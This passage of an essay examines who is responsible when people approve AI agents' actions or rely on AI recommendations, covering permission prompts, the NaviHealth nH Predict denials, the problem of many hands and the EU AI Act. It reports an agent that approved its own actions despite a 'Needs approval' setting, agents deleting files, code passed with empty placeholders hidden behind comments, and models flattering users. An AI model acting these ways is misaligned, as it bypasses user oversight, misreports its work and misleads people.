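| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. She may have read the code in those pull requests and found nothing wrong, but reading it as carefully as before would have taken her about twice as long.

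The proportion of changes that the company later reversed did not rise. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though it would not reveal unnoticed defects or hard-to-maintain code. Even if quality did not fall, fewer people could explain the code. When an engineer wrote a change and a colleague discussed it, at least two people knew the reasons for it. About a third of the changes now reached the company's products without a second person reviewing them, and an AI system had written most of them.

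### Is clicking "approve" a decision?

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless and a careful user would approve them too, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless.

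A better test is whether users refuse when they should. According to the software vendor Hyrax, 1,053 testers each faced a dangerous command among ordinary requests, and 143 (13.6%) stopped it. The share who stopped it fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic presented its data in support of letting the classifier replace most approvals, so it had an interest in the result.

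Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes before it starts work. Users may read plans but approve single requests without reading them, or plans may contain more to disagree with. Either way, a user who often rejects plans is clearly making decisions about them.

An approval is a decision only if the user can tell what she is approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files, and found 31 in which the approval request showed a command but not its effects. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in setup.py. A user who approves it without opening the file doesn't know what she is letting the agent do.

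Her answer must also depend on what the request contains. If she would have clicked "yes" whatever it contained, her click is a formality, like the approvals of the recruiter who accepted 200 recommendations unread. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than what the user wants. A company that treats the clicks as evidence of consent may therefore be mistaken.

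Finally, the approval request has to reach the user before the agent acts. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that Claude sometimes approved actions itself when the user had selected "Needs approval". In one case it created an email draft without asking. The draft was harmless, but a user with this setting could reasonably believe that she had approved everything the agent did. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that users of 5 of the 30 agents could not easily intervene once a task had begun.

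A user who turns approvals off may be making a more genuine decision than one who approves every request without reading it. In 80 of the 290 reports about files, users had let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of requests per session. These users knew they were accepting a risk, while a user who approves everything unread takes much the same risk but may think she is guarding against it.

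Users who stop approving each action can still supervise an agent. According to Blockchain News, an Anthropic study of Claude Code found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that users interrupted in 3.5–5.2% of turns and objected to the result after about 46% of their prompts. Many users evidently look at what an agent produces, but an objection comes too late if the agent has already deleted the files.

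Employers could ask for fewer approvals and place them where they matter. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) suggests that agents confirm the goal and scope before starting, then take low-risk actions on their own and get approval for risky ones. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming an agent's work at intermediate points shortened tasks by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred it. This shows that such checks can be convenient, but not that they prevent serious harm. Someone also has to review what the agent did between checks, but only 20% of the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* kept or audited records of their agents' actions.

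### Is the user like an employer?

People expect an employer to answer for her staff's work even though she doesn't read every email they send. Peter Drucker advised managers to set goals and limits beforehand, stay out of the way and assess the results. This resembles anticipatory oversight and suggests that a user can be responsible for an agent's work without seeing each step. If the group leader's human secretary had neglected the students, the leader would owe them an answer too.

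But an employer can leave much unsaid, because a secretary learns from training, colleagues and office gossip what the group leader cares about. If the secretary seems to have misunderstood, the leader can talk to him and usually tell whether he now understands. Baum and colleagues point out that none of this is reliable with an AI agent, so the user has to state explicitly what an employee would pick up. If Sumner had asked an experienced engineer to make the code compile, the engineer would have known that empty placeholders didn't count.

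The comparison also fails when we assign blame. If the engineer had used placeholders anyway and hidden them behind long comments, he would have been to blame, and Sumner might have been blameless for trusting him. An AI agent can't take on any of the blame, at least if Sparrow is right that machines can't be responsible. Unlike an employer who says "my secretary did it", a user who says "the agent did it" has not named another responsible person.

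*The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) argues that calling an agent "autonomous" encourages this mistake. If an agent deletes a company's database, the word seems to explain what happened, even though somebody gave the agent permission to delete things and somebody decided to use it there. The paper is right that investigators should start with those choices, but they don't show that anyone chose the deletion. The agent may have needed permission to delete files to do its job, and the person who granted it may have had good reason to think the agent would use it properly.

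In some ways a user has more control than an employer. She can test an agent on copies of her files, read a full record of its actions if the software keeps one, and change the behaviour of 64 copies of the agent with one instruction, as Sumner did. An employer can't test a new secretary on his first month's work before hiring him, so a user who could easily have tested her agent and didn't has a weaker excuse than an employer whose new secretary made the same mistake.

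## How is responsibility divided among users, employers and developers?

Sumner instructed his agents, checked their work and merged the result himself, so anyone with a complaint about Bun knew whom to ask first. In most organisations several people share this work. One company builds a system and another buys it, a manager sets the targets, one employee prepares each case and a colleague approves it. Each may know or control something that the others don't.

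### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials. He argued that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to identify who is morally responsible for the results. Thompson preferred to ask what each official contributed and whether she has a good excuse, such as ignorance or compulsion. He rejected holding the top official responsible for everything, whether or not she could have known about it, and holding the whole group responsible, which can leave no individual accountable.

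When many people contribute to a harm, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. Helen Nissenbaum applied this idea, known as the problem of many hands, to computers in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The software contained errors, but poor testing, exaggerated safety claims and a slow response to the first accidents also contributed, and each involved different people. Nissenbaum described three other obstacles to accountability: people treat bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and software companies insist on owning their products while disclaiming liability for them.

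Sometimes the only difficulty is that nobody can find out who is responsible. Suppose an official at a benefits office approves the wrongful refusal of a claim without reading the file, and the office loses the record of who approved it. The official is to blame, and the office could have identified her with better records.

Even a complete record of who did what may leave nobody to blame. Suppose it shows that the developer tested the system properly, the manager bought it on good evidence, the official followed a sensible procedure, and each had good reason to trust the others' work. Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart focus on this kind of responsibility gap in *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* (2015). It may be reasonable to hold a group responsible for an outcome but unreasonable to hold any single member responsible. Matthias blamed such gaps on machines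 that learn, but dividing up the work can produce one even if the software is entirely predictable.

Several people can also each be fully to blame. If two people knowingly push a stranger's car off a cliff, neither can claim to be only half responsible because the other was pushing too.

### Three reviewers and two signatures

Suppose an AI system recommends refusing a man's claim for disability benefits. Ana, Ben and Cleo each review the recommendation, and the office refuses the claim if at least two of them sign. All three sign, and the refusal turns out to be wrong. Ana can point out that her signature made no difference, since Ben's and Cleo's would have been enough. Ben and Cleo can each say the same about their own signatures.

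Courts often decide whether someone caused a harm by asking whether it would have happened but for that person's act. By this test, neither Ana, Ben nor Cleo caused the refusal. But the claim failed because of their signatures, so the test must be incomplete.

The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed another test, under which a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS). Ana's and Ben's signatures are together sufficient for a refusal, whatever Cleo does. Ben's signature alone is not sufficient, so Ana's is a necessary element of that set and therefore a cause. Ben's and Cleo's signatures are causes for the same reason.

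In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers (2023) thinks Wright's test needs a further condition, because it gives absurd results when one event leads to another. For example, an assassin might hold his fire when shooting would have made the victim collapse out of the way of a second assassin's bullet. The test then counts holding fire as a cause of the death. Beckers adds the condition that a different choice would not have caused the outcome by the same route. Ana's signature still qualifies as a cause, because declining to sign would have contributed nothing to the refusal.

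For Beckers, causing an outcome is not enough for responsibility. The person must also have believed either

- that another choice would have made the outcome less likely, or
- that another choice would have left it equally likely but made her less likely to be a cause of it.

Suppose Ana thinks that each of her two colleagues will sign with probability p, independently of the other. If she signs, the office will refuse the claim as long as at least one colleague also signs, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)². If she doesn't sign, the office will refuse the claim only if both colleagues sign, which has probability p².

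| Chance that each colleague signs | Refusal if Ana signs | Refusal if she doesn't | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 25% | 50 points |
| 90% | 99% | 81% | 18 points |
| 99% | 99.99% | 98.01% | 1.98 points |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Ana meets Beckers's conditions in every row. In the last row she couldn't have made the refusal any less likely, but she could have avoided being one of its causes. On his account, then, she can't excuse herself by saying "They would have refused it anyway." He compares such cases to a firing squad, where nobody would be responsible for the death if each member were excused because the others were certain to shoot.

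Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility, which has two parts. The first is the difference in the last column. The second is how much more likely Ana was to be a cause if she signed, with a weight that he leaves open. Unless that weight is large, Ana is less responsible in an office where everyone signs everything than in one where her colleagues think for themselves. This may be a fair measure of her influence, but it would be a strange measure of blame, because bad habits in the office would reduce the blame of everyone who shared them.

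The order of the signatures can also affect who caused the refusal. Suppose the office sends it out as soon as it has two signatures, and Cleo signs an hour later. She then caused nothing, like an assassin whose bullet arrives after the victim has already fallen. Beckers says the late assassin's act is still blameworthy. Likewise, if Cleo signed without reading the file, signing late doesn't make her any less careless.

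Beckers's conditions don't distinguish a careful reviewer from a careless one. Suppose Ana read the whole file, and the mistake was in a medical report that she had no reason to doubt. She is as responsible for the refusal, in his sense, as a colleague who read nothing, because both knew that signing made a refusal more likely. Beckers accepts that blame requires more. He also assumes that the agent had control over the act. That assumption is easier to make about a computer program, his main concern, than about a reviewer who has a few seconds for each case. To decide whether Ana is to blame, we have to ask whether she was in a position to know that the refusal was *wrong*.

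The office could give each reviewer more power by requiring all three signatures for a refusal, so that any reviewer could prevent one. If her two colleagues each sign 90% of the time, Ana's signature would raise the chance of a refusal from 0 to 81%. But one mistaken reviewer could then block correct refusals.

### An estimate of 16.6 days

In 2019, Frances Walter, an 85-year-old from Wisconsin, was in a nursing home with a shattered shoulder. As Ross and Herman (2023) reported for the health news site STAT, a program called nH Predict estimated that she would be ready to leave after 16.6 days. The program compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with the records of 6 million earlier patients. It belonged to NaviHealth, a company that managed nursing home care for her insurer, Security Health Plan.

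A medical director at NaviHealth cited the estimate to argue that Walter had recovered enough to lose her coverage. On the 17th day, the insurer stopped paying. Her medical notes showed that she was in extreme pain and could not dress, go to the bathroom or push a walker without help. More than a year later, after she had used up her life savings, a federal judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of treatment.

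UnitedHealth, the largest health insurer in the United States, bought NaviHealth in 2020. Ross and Herman describe how the company divided the work afterward. Case managers, often trained therapists, gathered a patient's records, ran the program and spoke to the patient or her family. They then either asked for more time or recommended that the company stop paying. Physicians made the final decision.

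According to internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained, NaviHealth expected case managers in 2022 to keep nursing home stays within 3% of the program's estimates. In 2023 it lowered the limit to less than 1%. The target applied to a case manager's patients as a group, so if the program estimated 100 days in total for ten patients, they could stay for 101. Amber Lynch, a former case manager, said NaviHealth fired her for missing this and other targets and for falling behind with her paperwork.

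UnitedHealth said NaviHealth neither used a tool to deny care nor encouraged its employees to do so. It said medical directors made adverse coverage decisions based on Medicare's criteria. A NaviHealth spokesperson added that the 1% target was one of several performance measures and that managers did not apply it to individual patients. KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* quotes a statement in which another spokesperson described the program's predictions as "estimates only".

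A group of patients and their families, not including Walter's, sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. They allege that the company used nH Predict in place of physicians, and that patients who appealed won more than 90% of the time. Even if that figure is right, the share of all denials that were wrong may be lower, since patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim noted that UnitedHealth denies using nH Predict, but he did not decide whether the allegations were true. He dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them, but allowed two to proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith.

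The contract claims concern who made the decisions. UnitedHealth's insurance documents stated that its clinical staff and physicians would decide on patients' care. The court allowed the patients to seek evidence about the program because they were asking whether the insurer had kept this promise (Chipman and Graham, 2026, *AI in insurance coverage decisions*). In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealthcare to hand over a wide range of documents, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*.

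If the former employees' accounts are accurate, NaviHealth split the knowledge and authority a person needs to be responsible for a denial among different people. The case manager knew the patient but couldn't approve a longer stay, while the physician who could approve one had never met the patient and may not have read what the case manager wrote. The managers who set the target could change it but knew nothing about the particular patient. Still, they didn't need to know Walter or any other patient to foresee that a 1% target would discourage case managers from asking for more time. They could be directly responsible for imposing that pressure even if nobody met all the conditions for responsibility for a particular wrongful denial.

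### The person nearest to the accident

Lynch told patients' families that she was only a messenger, but some of them screamed at her anyway because she was the person they could see. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named people in this position after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, although she had little control over what it did. This protects the reputation of the system and the companies behind it.

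Elish warns that people tend to blame the person nearest to a failure, but that person may still be at fault. Lynch could not make the final decision, but NaviHealth's physicians could. In 2021, case managers complained that one physician kept cutting off patients they had clearly marked as not ready to leave, including some who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager told Ross and Herman that the company knew of no such complaints and trained its physicians to read everything. Prashant Vaishnava, a former medical director at a similar company, said that a reviewer is responsible for all the information in front of her, whether it is two pages or 300.

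That is a reasonable standard for a physician who has time to read 300 pages. If the company doesn't give her the time, it can't fairly hold her to that standard, though she may still be to blame for signing as if she had met it. UnitedHealth's statement that medical directors make the decisions may be true, but it would not show how responsible those directors were for them.

### How warnings disappear on the way up

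Even with plenty of time, a physician could fail to learn what she needs to know. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) considers decisions in which several people or programs prepare the analysis and someone else authorises the result. An analyst might write that option A is best if demand stays above a certain level and a particular supplier remains available, and that she is moderately confident. Others may then shorten the report, each sensibly, until the executive reads only that the analysis identified option A as optimal.

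Hill calls this loss of important conditions and doubts "qualification attrition". It results in a "formation–authorisation gap" between the grounds someone would need to authorise a decision responsibly and the grounds she can find, understand and challenge. This gap differs from a lack of explanation from the AI system. A decision can have a large gap even when the program that contributed to it is perfectly explainable, because colleagues may later drop the program's warnings. If evidence of a program's limits reaches the person who signs, the gap can be small even without an explanation. A short report can also avoid leaving a gap if it keeps the points that matter.

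An estimate like Walter's seems vulnerable to this process. A program can show its users roughly how long similar patients stayed, but the biostatistician Ruth Etzioni told Ross and Herman that patients who are sicker than average could lose their care too early if an insurer relies on an average. A figure of 16.6 days doesn't show that risk, and its decimal place suggests a precision that nobody could have about an old woman's recovery. Someone who receives the figure as a target discharge date may no longer think of it as a guess.

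Hill's theory doesn't fit every part of the case. The case managers had written down that certain patients were not ready to leave, so the warnings may have reached the physician's desk intact. If she didn't read them, the problem was negligence or lack of time, and better summaries would not have solved it. Researchers have also yet to test Hill's account. He suggests comparing decisions in which the analysis was equally good and people relied on it equally sensibly. If a larger gap between those who prepared a decision and those who authorised it doesn't make poorly supported decisions more likely in that comparison, the concept adds little.

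### Sharing responsibility

People who share a decision can usually find an excuse in how the work is organised. In her writing on sweatshops, the political philosopher Iris Marion Young described three such excuses. People say that they didn't know enough, that they were only working for someone else, or that one person can't change anything. Any of the three reviewers could give all three excuses.

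Young proposed that those who take part in an unjust arrangement or benefit from it share a responsibility to change it, each according to their position and power. She didn't think the answer was to blame everyone. *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Buddeberg, 2026) combines her proposal with the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel's idea that people who can discuss their problems with one another are jointly responsible for finding and solving them, and for making sure that somebody takes on each task.

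Buddeberg argues that people act for reasons in a world they share with others, and that by acting they claim to be able to justify themselves to those affected. But many people's actions can combine into a result that none of them could foresee or justify alone. They therefore have to examine together what they are doing and whether the rules they follow are just. An insurer would have to ask whether it should use estimated stays as targets at all, as well as who missed the target.

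This kind of responsibility is useful where blame doesn't apply. Ana can't escape it by showing that her signature made no difference, because it concerns what she will do about the two-signature rule from now on. It also applies to people who never see a file, such as the developer and the manager who bought the system.

A duty that everyone shares is easy for each person to neglect. Buddeberg partly answers this objection by making the duty depend on a person's power, so that an executive owes much more than a case manager. Apel's requirement that somebody assign the tasks also helps. Even so, a patient who has lost her coverage needs a particular person to reconsider her case. Shared responsibility can lead people to create that job, but it is no substitute for having someone in it. Young's view that victims also share the responsibility is harder to accept. She thought they knew most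 about the injustice and had the strongest motive to fight it. That is true of many patients' families, but Walter was already fighting one denial while she used up her savings to pay for her care.

Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that oversight depends on the relationships among the people around an AI system as much as on the user's relationship with the system. Professionals develop their expertise partly by asking each other for advice and disagreeing. AI can discourage this, because a confident answer makes a colleague's opinion seem unnecessary. Banks cites a study in which leading language models endorsed their users' judgments 49% more often than people did. Users preferred the models that did this, and Banks expects these users to become less tolerant of criticism from colleagues.

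Her argument suggests that the causal tests left out persuasion. Ana can't stop the refusal by withholding her signature, but she can tell Ben and Cleo what worries her about the file, and if she convinces them both, the office won't refuse the claim. Talking also carries a risk, since a confident colleague can spread a mistake to the other two. The office could reduce that risk and keep most of the benefit by having the reviewers write down their own views before they talk.

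Banks also wants developers and users to work together. Developers should study how people use a system at work, while users can help to monitor it and improve its data. She relies mainly on research in sociology and organisational studies, and she doesn't test whether better relationships lead reviewers to catch more errors. But a developer probably couldn't find out about a problem like NaviHealth's from the software alone. Several former employees told Ross and Herman that they found the program helpful and objected only to how the company used it.

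### What others owe the user

Blaming a user for a wrong decision assumes she could have recognised the mistake and done something about it. An employer or developer who withheld what she needed to do so can't fairly put the whole blame on her. Their duties to her therefore depend on what she needs to recognise mistakes and act on them.

The developer should tell the user what the output measures. An estimate of how long a patient will stay in a nursing home is different from an estimate of how long the patient needs to stay, though the two sound alike. The physician and researcher Ziad Obermeyer told Ross and Herman that people also leave nursing homes because they run out of money or have bad insurance, and a program trained on their stays will learn from those departures too. The developer should also provide evidence of how well the system works and for whom. NaviHealth had published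 no studies of nH Predict's performance in practice. A user who has to rule out discrimination also needs some evidence of what led to the particular recommendation.

Only the employer can give a physician or case manager enough time and access to the full file. One NaviHealth case manager had 27 patients, and as many as 40 in one recent week, and said it was impossible to do the work properly for all of them. The employer must also give physicians and case managers the authority to disagree with an estimate without being punished. If they lose their jobs for disagreeing too often, they have less authority than their job descriptions suggest.

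The employer also has a less obvious duty to tell Ana what her signature means. Ana may believe she is only confirming that the form is complete, because she assumes Ben and Cleo check the medical evidence. If they assume the same about her, all three sign without reading the file. The employer can prevent this by assigning each check to a particular person or telling all three to read everything.

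Finally, the employer should find out whether people can oversee the system effectively. Sterz and colleagues discuss Ben Green, who examined 41 policies on human oversight from around the world and found little evidence that people could provide the protection expected of them. Green wants organisations to produce such evidence before they rely on human oversight. If trained reviewers with enough time still miss most of the errors in a trial, it would be unreasonable to blame the next reviewer who misses one.

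No employer fulfils all of these duties perfectly, but a failing excuses a user only if it helps to explain her mistake. A physician who had an hour and a clear note saying "still needs intravenous antibiotics" can't defend a denial by pointing out that nobody had published a study of the software. A user who lacks something important should also say so if she safely can. If Ana has had no time to read the file, she could write that on the form instead of signing as though she had read it. If she told her manager last month that she had no time, the manager can't claim not to have known.

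### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act divides the duties for high-risk systems, which include software that screens job applicants, between providers and deployers. The provider is usually the developer, and the deployer is the organisation that uses the system, such as Herbert's employer.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the automatic records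 under their control for at least six months.

| What the user needs | Who can supply it | Coverage in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of what the system can and can't do | Developer | Article 14 |
| A way to disregard or reverse its output | Developer and employer | Article 14 |
| Competence, training and authority | Employer | Article 26 |
| Enough time for each case | Employer | Perhaps "necessary support" in Article 26 |
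| Freedom to disagree without a penalty | Employer | Perhaps "authority" in Article 26 |
| Evidence that people in her role catch errors | Developer and employer | Neither Article mentions it |

Sterz and colleagues tested their account of effective oversight against Article 14 and consider the account more general and more practically useful than the Article's requirements. The Article covers much of what they call causal power, through the ability to reverse an output or stop the system, and much of what they call epistemic access. It does less for self-control, because knowing about automation bias won't keep an overseer alert through hours of dull work or give them more than 58 seconds for a file. It also has no equivalent of their condition of fitting intentions, so a prejudiced overseer could have everything it lists.

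Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. With some exceptions in areas such as policing and border control, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Unlike the benefits office's rule, this lets either reviewer prevent a mistake. Separate confirmation matters because a second reviewer who copies the first adds no protection.

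These duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and access to public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Until then, an employer that ignores the list may not be breaking any rule of the AI Act, but its users need time and authority just as much.

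Another European law already limits how far a company can rely on someone else's employee to make the final decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation generally gives people the right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a woman in Germany who was refused a loan after the lender received information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, it told her the score and the general method but withheld the weight of each factor. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the lending decisions.

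The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, a gap in the law could leave the applicant without an explanation, because the lender couldn't explain a score it had not calculated, and the agency that could explain it would have no duty to do so.

This ruling addresses the problem of many hands by placing a duty on the organisation that has the knowledge. By the same reasoning, if Herbert nearly always follows the hiring system, its developer might be unable to avoid Article 22 by pointing out that he makes the final choice. How strongly he relies on the system would be a question of fact, which an employer's records could help to answer. For example, a target for staying within 1% of a system's estimates would be hard to reconcile with the claim that the estimates were only a guide. But the Court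 was interpreting data protection law, and it did not consider whether the bank employee who relied on a score was morally to blame for the refusal.

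## Can someone be responsible without knowledge or control?

After the SCHUFA ruling, a credit agency can owe an applicant an explanation even if nobody there deserves blame for the refusal of her loan. Some philosophers think moral responsibility can work similarly. On their views, Herbert might owe April something even though he could not have known the hiring system was biased against her.

These philosophers loosen or drop the epistemic condition, the control condition or both. One way to test each view is to ask whether it gives April someone to answer to without blaming a user who could not have known what was happening or could not have acted otherwise.

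### Too many responsible people

Kiener thinks the careful lorry driver owes the dead child's family an answer. For Kiener, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against that type of harm, even if she didn't foresee it and wasn't careless. Kiener holds that everyone who develops or uses hiring software has a duty to guard against discrimination by it, though what each person has to do depends on their role. On this view, Herbert is answerable to April, and so are the people who built, tested and bought the system. Kiener concludes that AI creates an abundance of responsible people rather than a gap in responsibility.

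In one of Kiener's examples, Carol programs a self-driving car to speed up when the road looks clear. Dan, the owner, fits fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. One day the software mistakes a break in the fog for a clear road, and the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash, but Kiener holds both people answerable for all of it. A smaller contribution may weaken someone's duty to answer, or make it sensible to ask someone else first, but it doesn't remove the duty.

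His argument builds on the legal philosopher John Gardner's view that a reason doesn't disappear when someone fails to act on it. If a father has good reason to take his children to the beach today but doesn't go, he has reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. The lorry driver had a duty to guard against accidents. Now that one has happened, part of the next best thing he can do is answer to the family, and refusing would show them disrespect.

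The comparison isn't exact. Kiener admits that the driver did everything his duty required, so the driver seems to have nothing to make up for. Kiener replies that the driver's precautions still failed to achieve their aim. He claims only that his view best explains why the driver shouldn't walk away, not that he has proved it. Ordinary kindness doesn't seem to explain this as well as a critic might claim, because a witness to the accident could also be kind to the family, yet they would have no right to demand an answer from her.

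Kiener's view passes the test when the user lacks knowledge. Herbert can tell April that he relied on an accredited system and had no reason to suspect it of bias. He doesn't have to know why the system excluded her, because Kiener takes answering to mean accounting for one's own conduct and acknowledging one's part in the harm.

But if the software sends out rejection letters whatever Herbert clicks, his click contributes nothing. He then doesn't meet Kiener's condition, which requires a causal contribution but not foresight or fault, and April would have to turn to whoever set up the software.

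### Volunteering to answer

Kiener thinks abundance creates a dilemma, because making everyone involved answer to April would be impractical, but picking out a few of them would be arbitrary and unjust. This may be less of a problem than he suggests. Given his own remarks about degrees of responsibility, April could start with those who contributed most.

Kiener's solution is for someone to take responsibility. David Enoch had argued that people can make themselves responsible by an act of will, and that they sometimes have a duty to do so. Critics objected that nobody can create responsibility out of nothing by declaring it. Kiener replies that the volunteer was already answerable, along with many others. By volunteering, she permits people to single her out, so it is not unjust to her when they do.

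For example, Herbert's head of department could write to April and offer to account for the whole decision. But this permission is worth little if the volunteer couldn't refuse. A company might press Herbert to come forward because he is easy to replace, which would make him a moral crumple zone with his apparent consent. In *Moral Entanglement*, Goetze (2021) considers it inappropriate when an employee accepts the blame for a boss's failures under threat of demotion.

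### Moral entanglement

Goetze thinks people can owe something for what others have done, even if they never agreed to. If a child at a family dinner angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap, the parents aren't to blame, but we expect them to apologise, make sure the cousin is unharmed and help clean up. We would think badly of them if they only told the child off, as a stranger at the next table might. Goetze describes the parents as morally entangled with what their child does. The child acted independently, but the parents' influence makes it hard to say where their agency ends and the child's begins.

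*Mind the Gap* (Goetze, 2022) applies the same idea to computer systems. Developers choose the training data and decide when training is complete, so the system's behaviour partly reflects their intentions even if they couldn't have predicted it. If the system harms someone, the developers, like the parents, can owe a response without being to blame. They may have to apologise, offer compensation, explain what happened or change the system.

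Goetze writes mainly about computing professionals but includes people who deploy or use a system. Herbert neither built nor chose the hiring software, but deciding whom to exclude is his job, so he is more than a bystander. Entanglement comes in degrees. Strong entanglement creates a duty to take responsibility, while weak entanglement creates only a reason to do so, which other considerations may outweigh. The developers therefore probably owe April more than Herbert does. This seems right because they can also repair the system.

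Goetze's way of measuring entanglement is less convincing. It depends largely on how important the connection is to a person's identity, so an emigrant with few remaining ties to her country might owe nothing for its wars. A programmer who loves her work would also owe April more than a colleague who does the same work only for the money. Goetze could reply that morality sometimes requires people to think of themselves in terms of their role, whether or not they do, but then the role would seem to explain the duty and identity would add little.

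Demands to take responsibility can also go too far. Goetze's example is the pressure on Muslims after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to answer for the violence of a few extremists. Goetze calls this overreach but leaves how to recognise it to later work.

Goetze and Enoch disagree about when the duty to make amends begins. Suppose a man's daughter commits a robbery, and he never apologises to the victims. Enoch thinks the father has failed to take on a duty to apologise, whereas Goetze thinks he already had that duty and has failed to fulfil it. Goetze's view is more useful to April because she would have a claim to an apology before anyone agreed to give her one.

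### Starting with the person affected

Most theories of responsibility begin with the person who acted. In *Narrative responsibility and artificial intelligence*, Coeckelbergh (2021) argues that people are also responsible *to* others, which he calls relational responsibility. People can't fulfil this responsibility if they follow an AI recommendation and can't explain their decision to those affected. He also asks who has power over whom, since employers and governments can put people in positions where they are unable to act responsibly.

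Knowledge matters at least as much on this account, because anyone who owes April an explanation needs to have one. On the traditional view, Herbert's ignorance excuses him. For Coeckelbergh, it also means that April hasn't received the explanation she is owed. He leaves open whether Herbert, his employer or the developer should provide it.

Coeckelbergh adds a responsibility to make sense of what happens, which he calls hermeneutic responsibility. When this takes the form of a story, as it usually does, he calls it narrative responsibility. After a plane crash, investigators may establish the causes and a court may decide who was at fault, but the relatives still have to work out what the deaths mean for their own lives. They can use the correlations and probabilities that AI produces in such a story, but these don't make a story on their own.

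April may need a story like this, since she could spend years wondering whether she is less able than she thought. But Coeckelbergh says narrative responsibility is mainly something people owe to themselves and their communities, and isn't really something others can demand. Goetze adapts the idea in a way that is more useful to April, arguing that the developers of a harmful system ought to help its victims make sense of what happened.

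### Do the facts or the reactions come first?

These disagreements partly reflect an older one about what responsibility is. On a response-independent theory, responsibility is a fact about a person that depends on such things as what she knew and controlled. Resentment can be a good guide to that fact but can also be mistaken. On a response-dependent theory, people's practices of holding one another responsible are more basic, and a person is responsible because it is fitting to respond to her with attitudes such as resentment. Many philosophers trace this view to P. F. Strawson's "Freedom and Resentment" (1962).

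Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), used this distinction to sort seven writers on responsibility gaps.

| | Believe in a gap | Deny that there is one |
|---|---|---|
| Facts come first | Robert Sparrow, Heather Roff | John Danaher, Steven Kraaijeveld, Johannes Himmelreich |
| Practices come first | None found | Daniel Tigard, Mark Coeckelbergh |

Oimann and Tollon don't find the empty cell surprising. If practices determine who is responsible, people can adapt their practices to a new technology.

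The choice of theory affects how one judges Herbert. A response-independent theorist asks what he could have known. He couldn't have known about the bias, so he isn't to blame for discriminating against April, however many people are angry with him. A response-dependent theorist asks whether their anger is fitting. At present this theorist would probably also find him blameless, since people usually stop being angry with someone when they learn that he couldn't have known.

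But suppose people came to treat approval of a recommendation as a guarantee that it was fair, and no longer accepted "I didn't know" as an excuse. They would be blaming Herbert unjustly on a response-independent theory, but he might really be to blame on a response-dependent one. April would then have someone to resent, but the response-dependent theory would fail the test because Herbert still couldn't have known.

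A standard objection to response-dependent theories is that young children wouldn't become blameworthy even if most people started blaming them. Defenders reply that blame must also be fitting, and that popular opinion doesn't decide whether it is. But if it is unfitting to blame children because they don't understand what they are doing, it also seems unfitting to blame Herbert, who didn't know what he was doing. The epistemic condition would then still apply to him, as part of what makes blame fitting.

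Tigard's version is gentler because it emphasises that people respond to one another in several ways. For example, they could ask Herbert for his reasons without resenting him.

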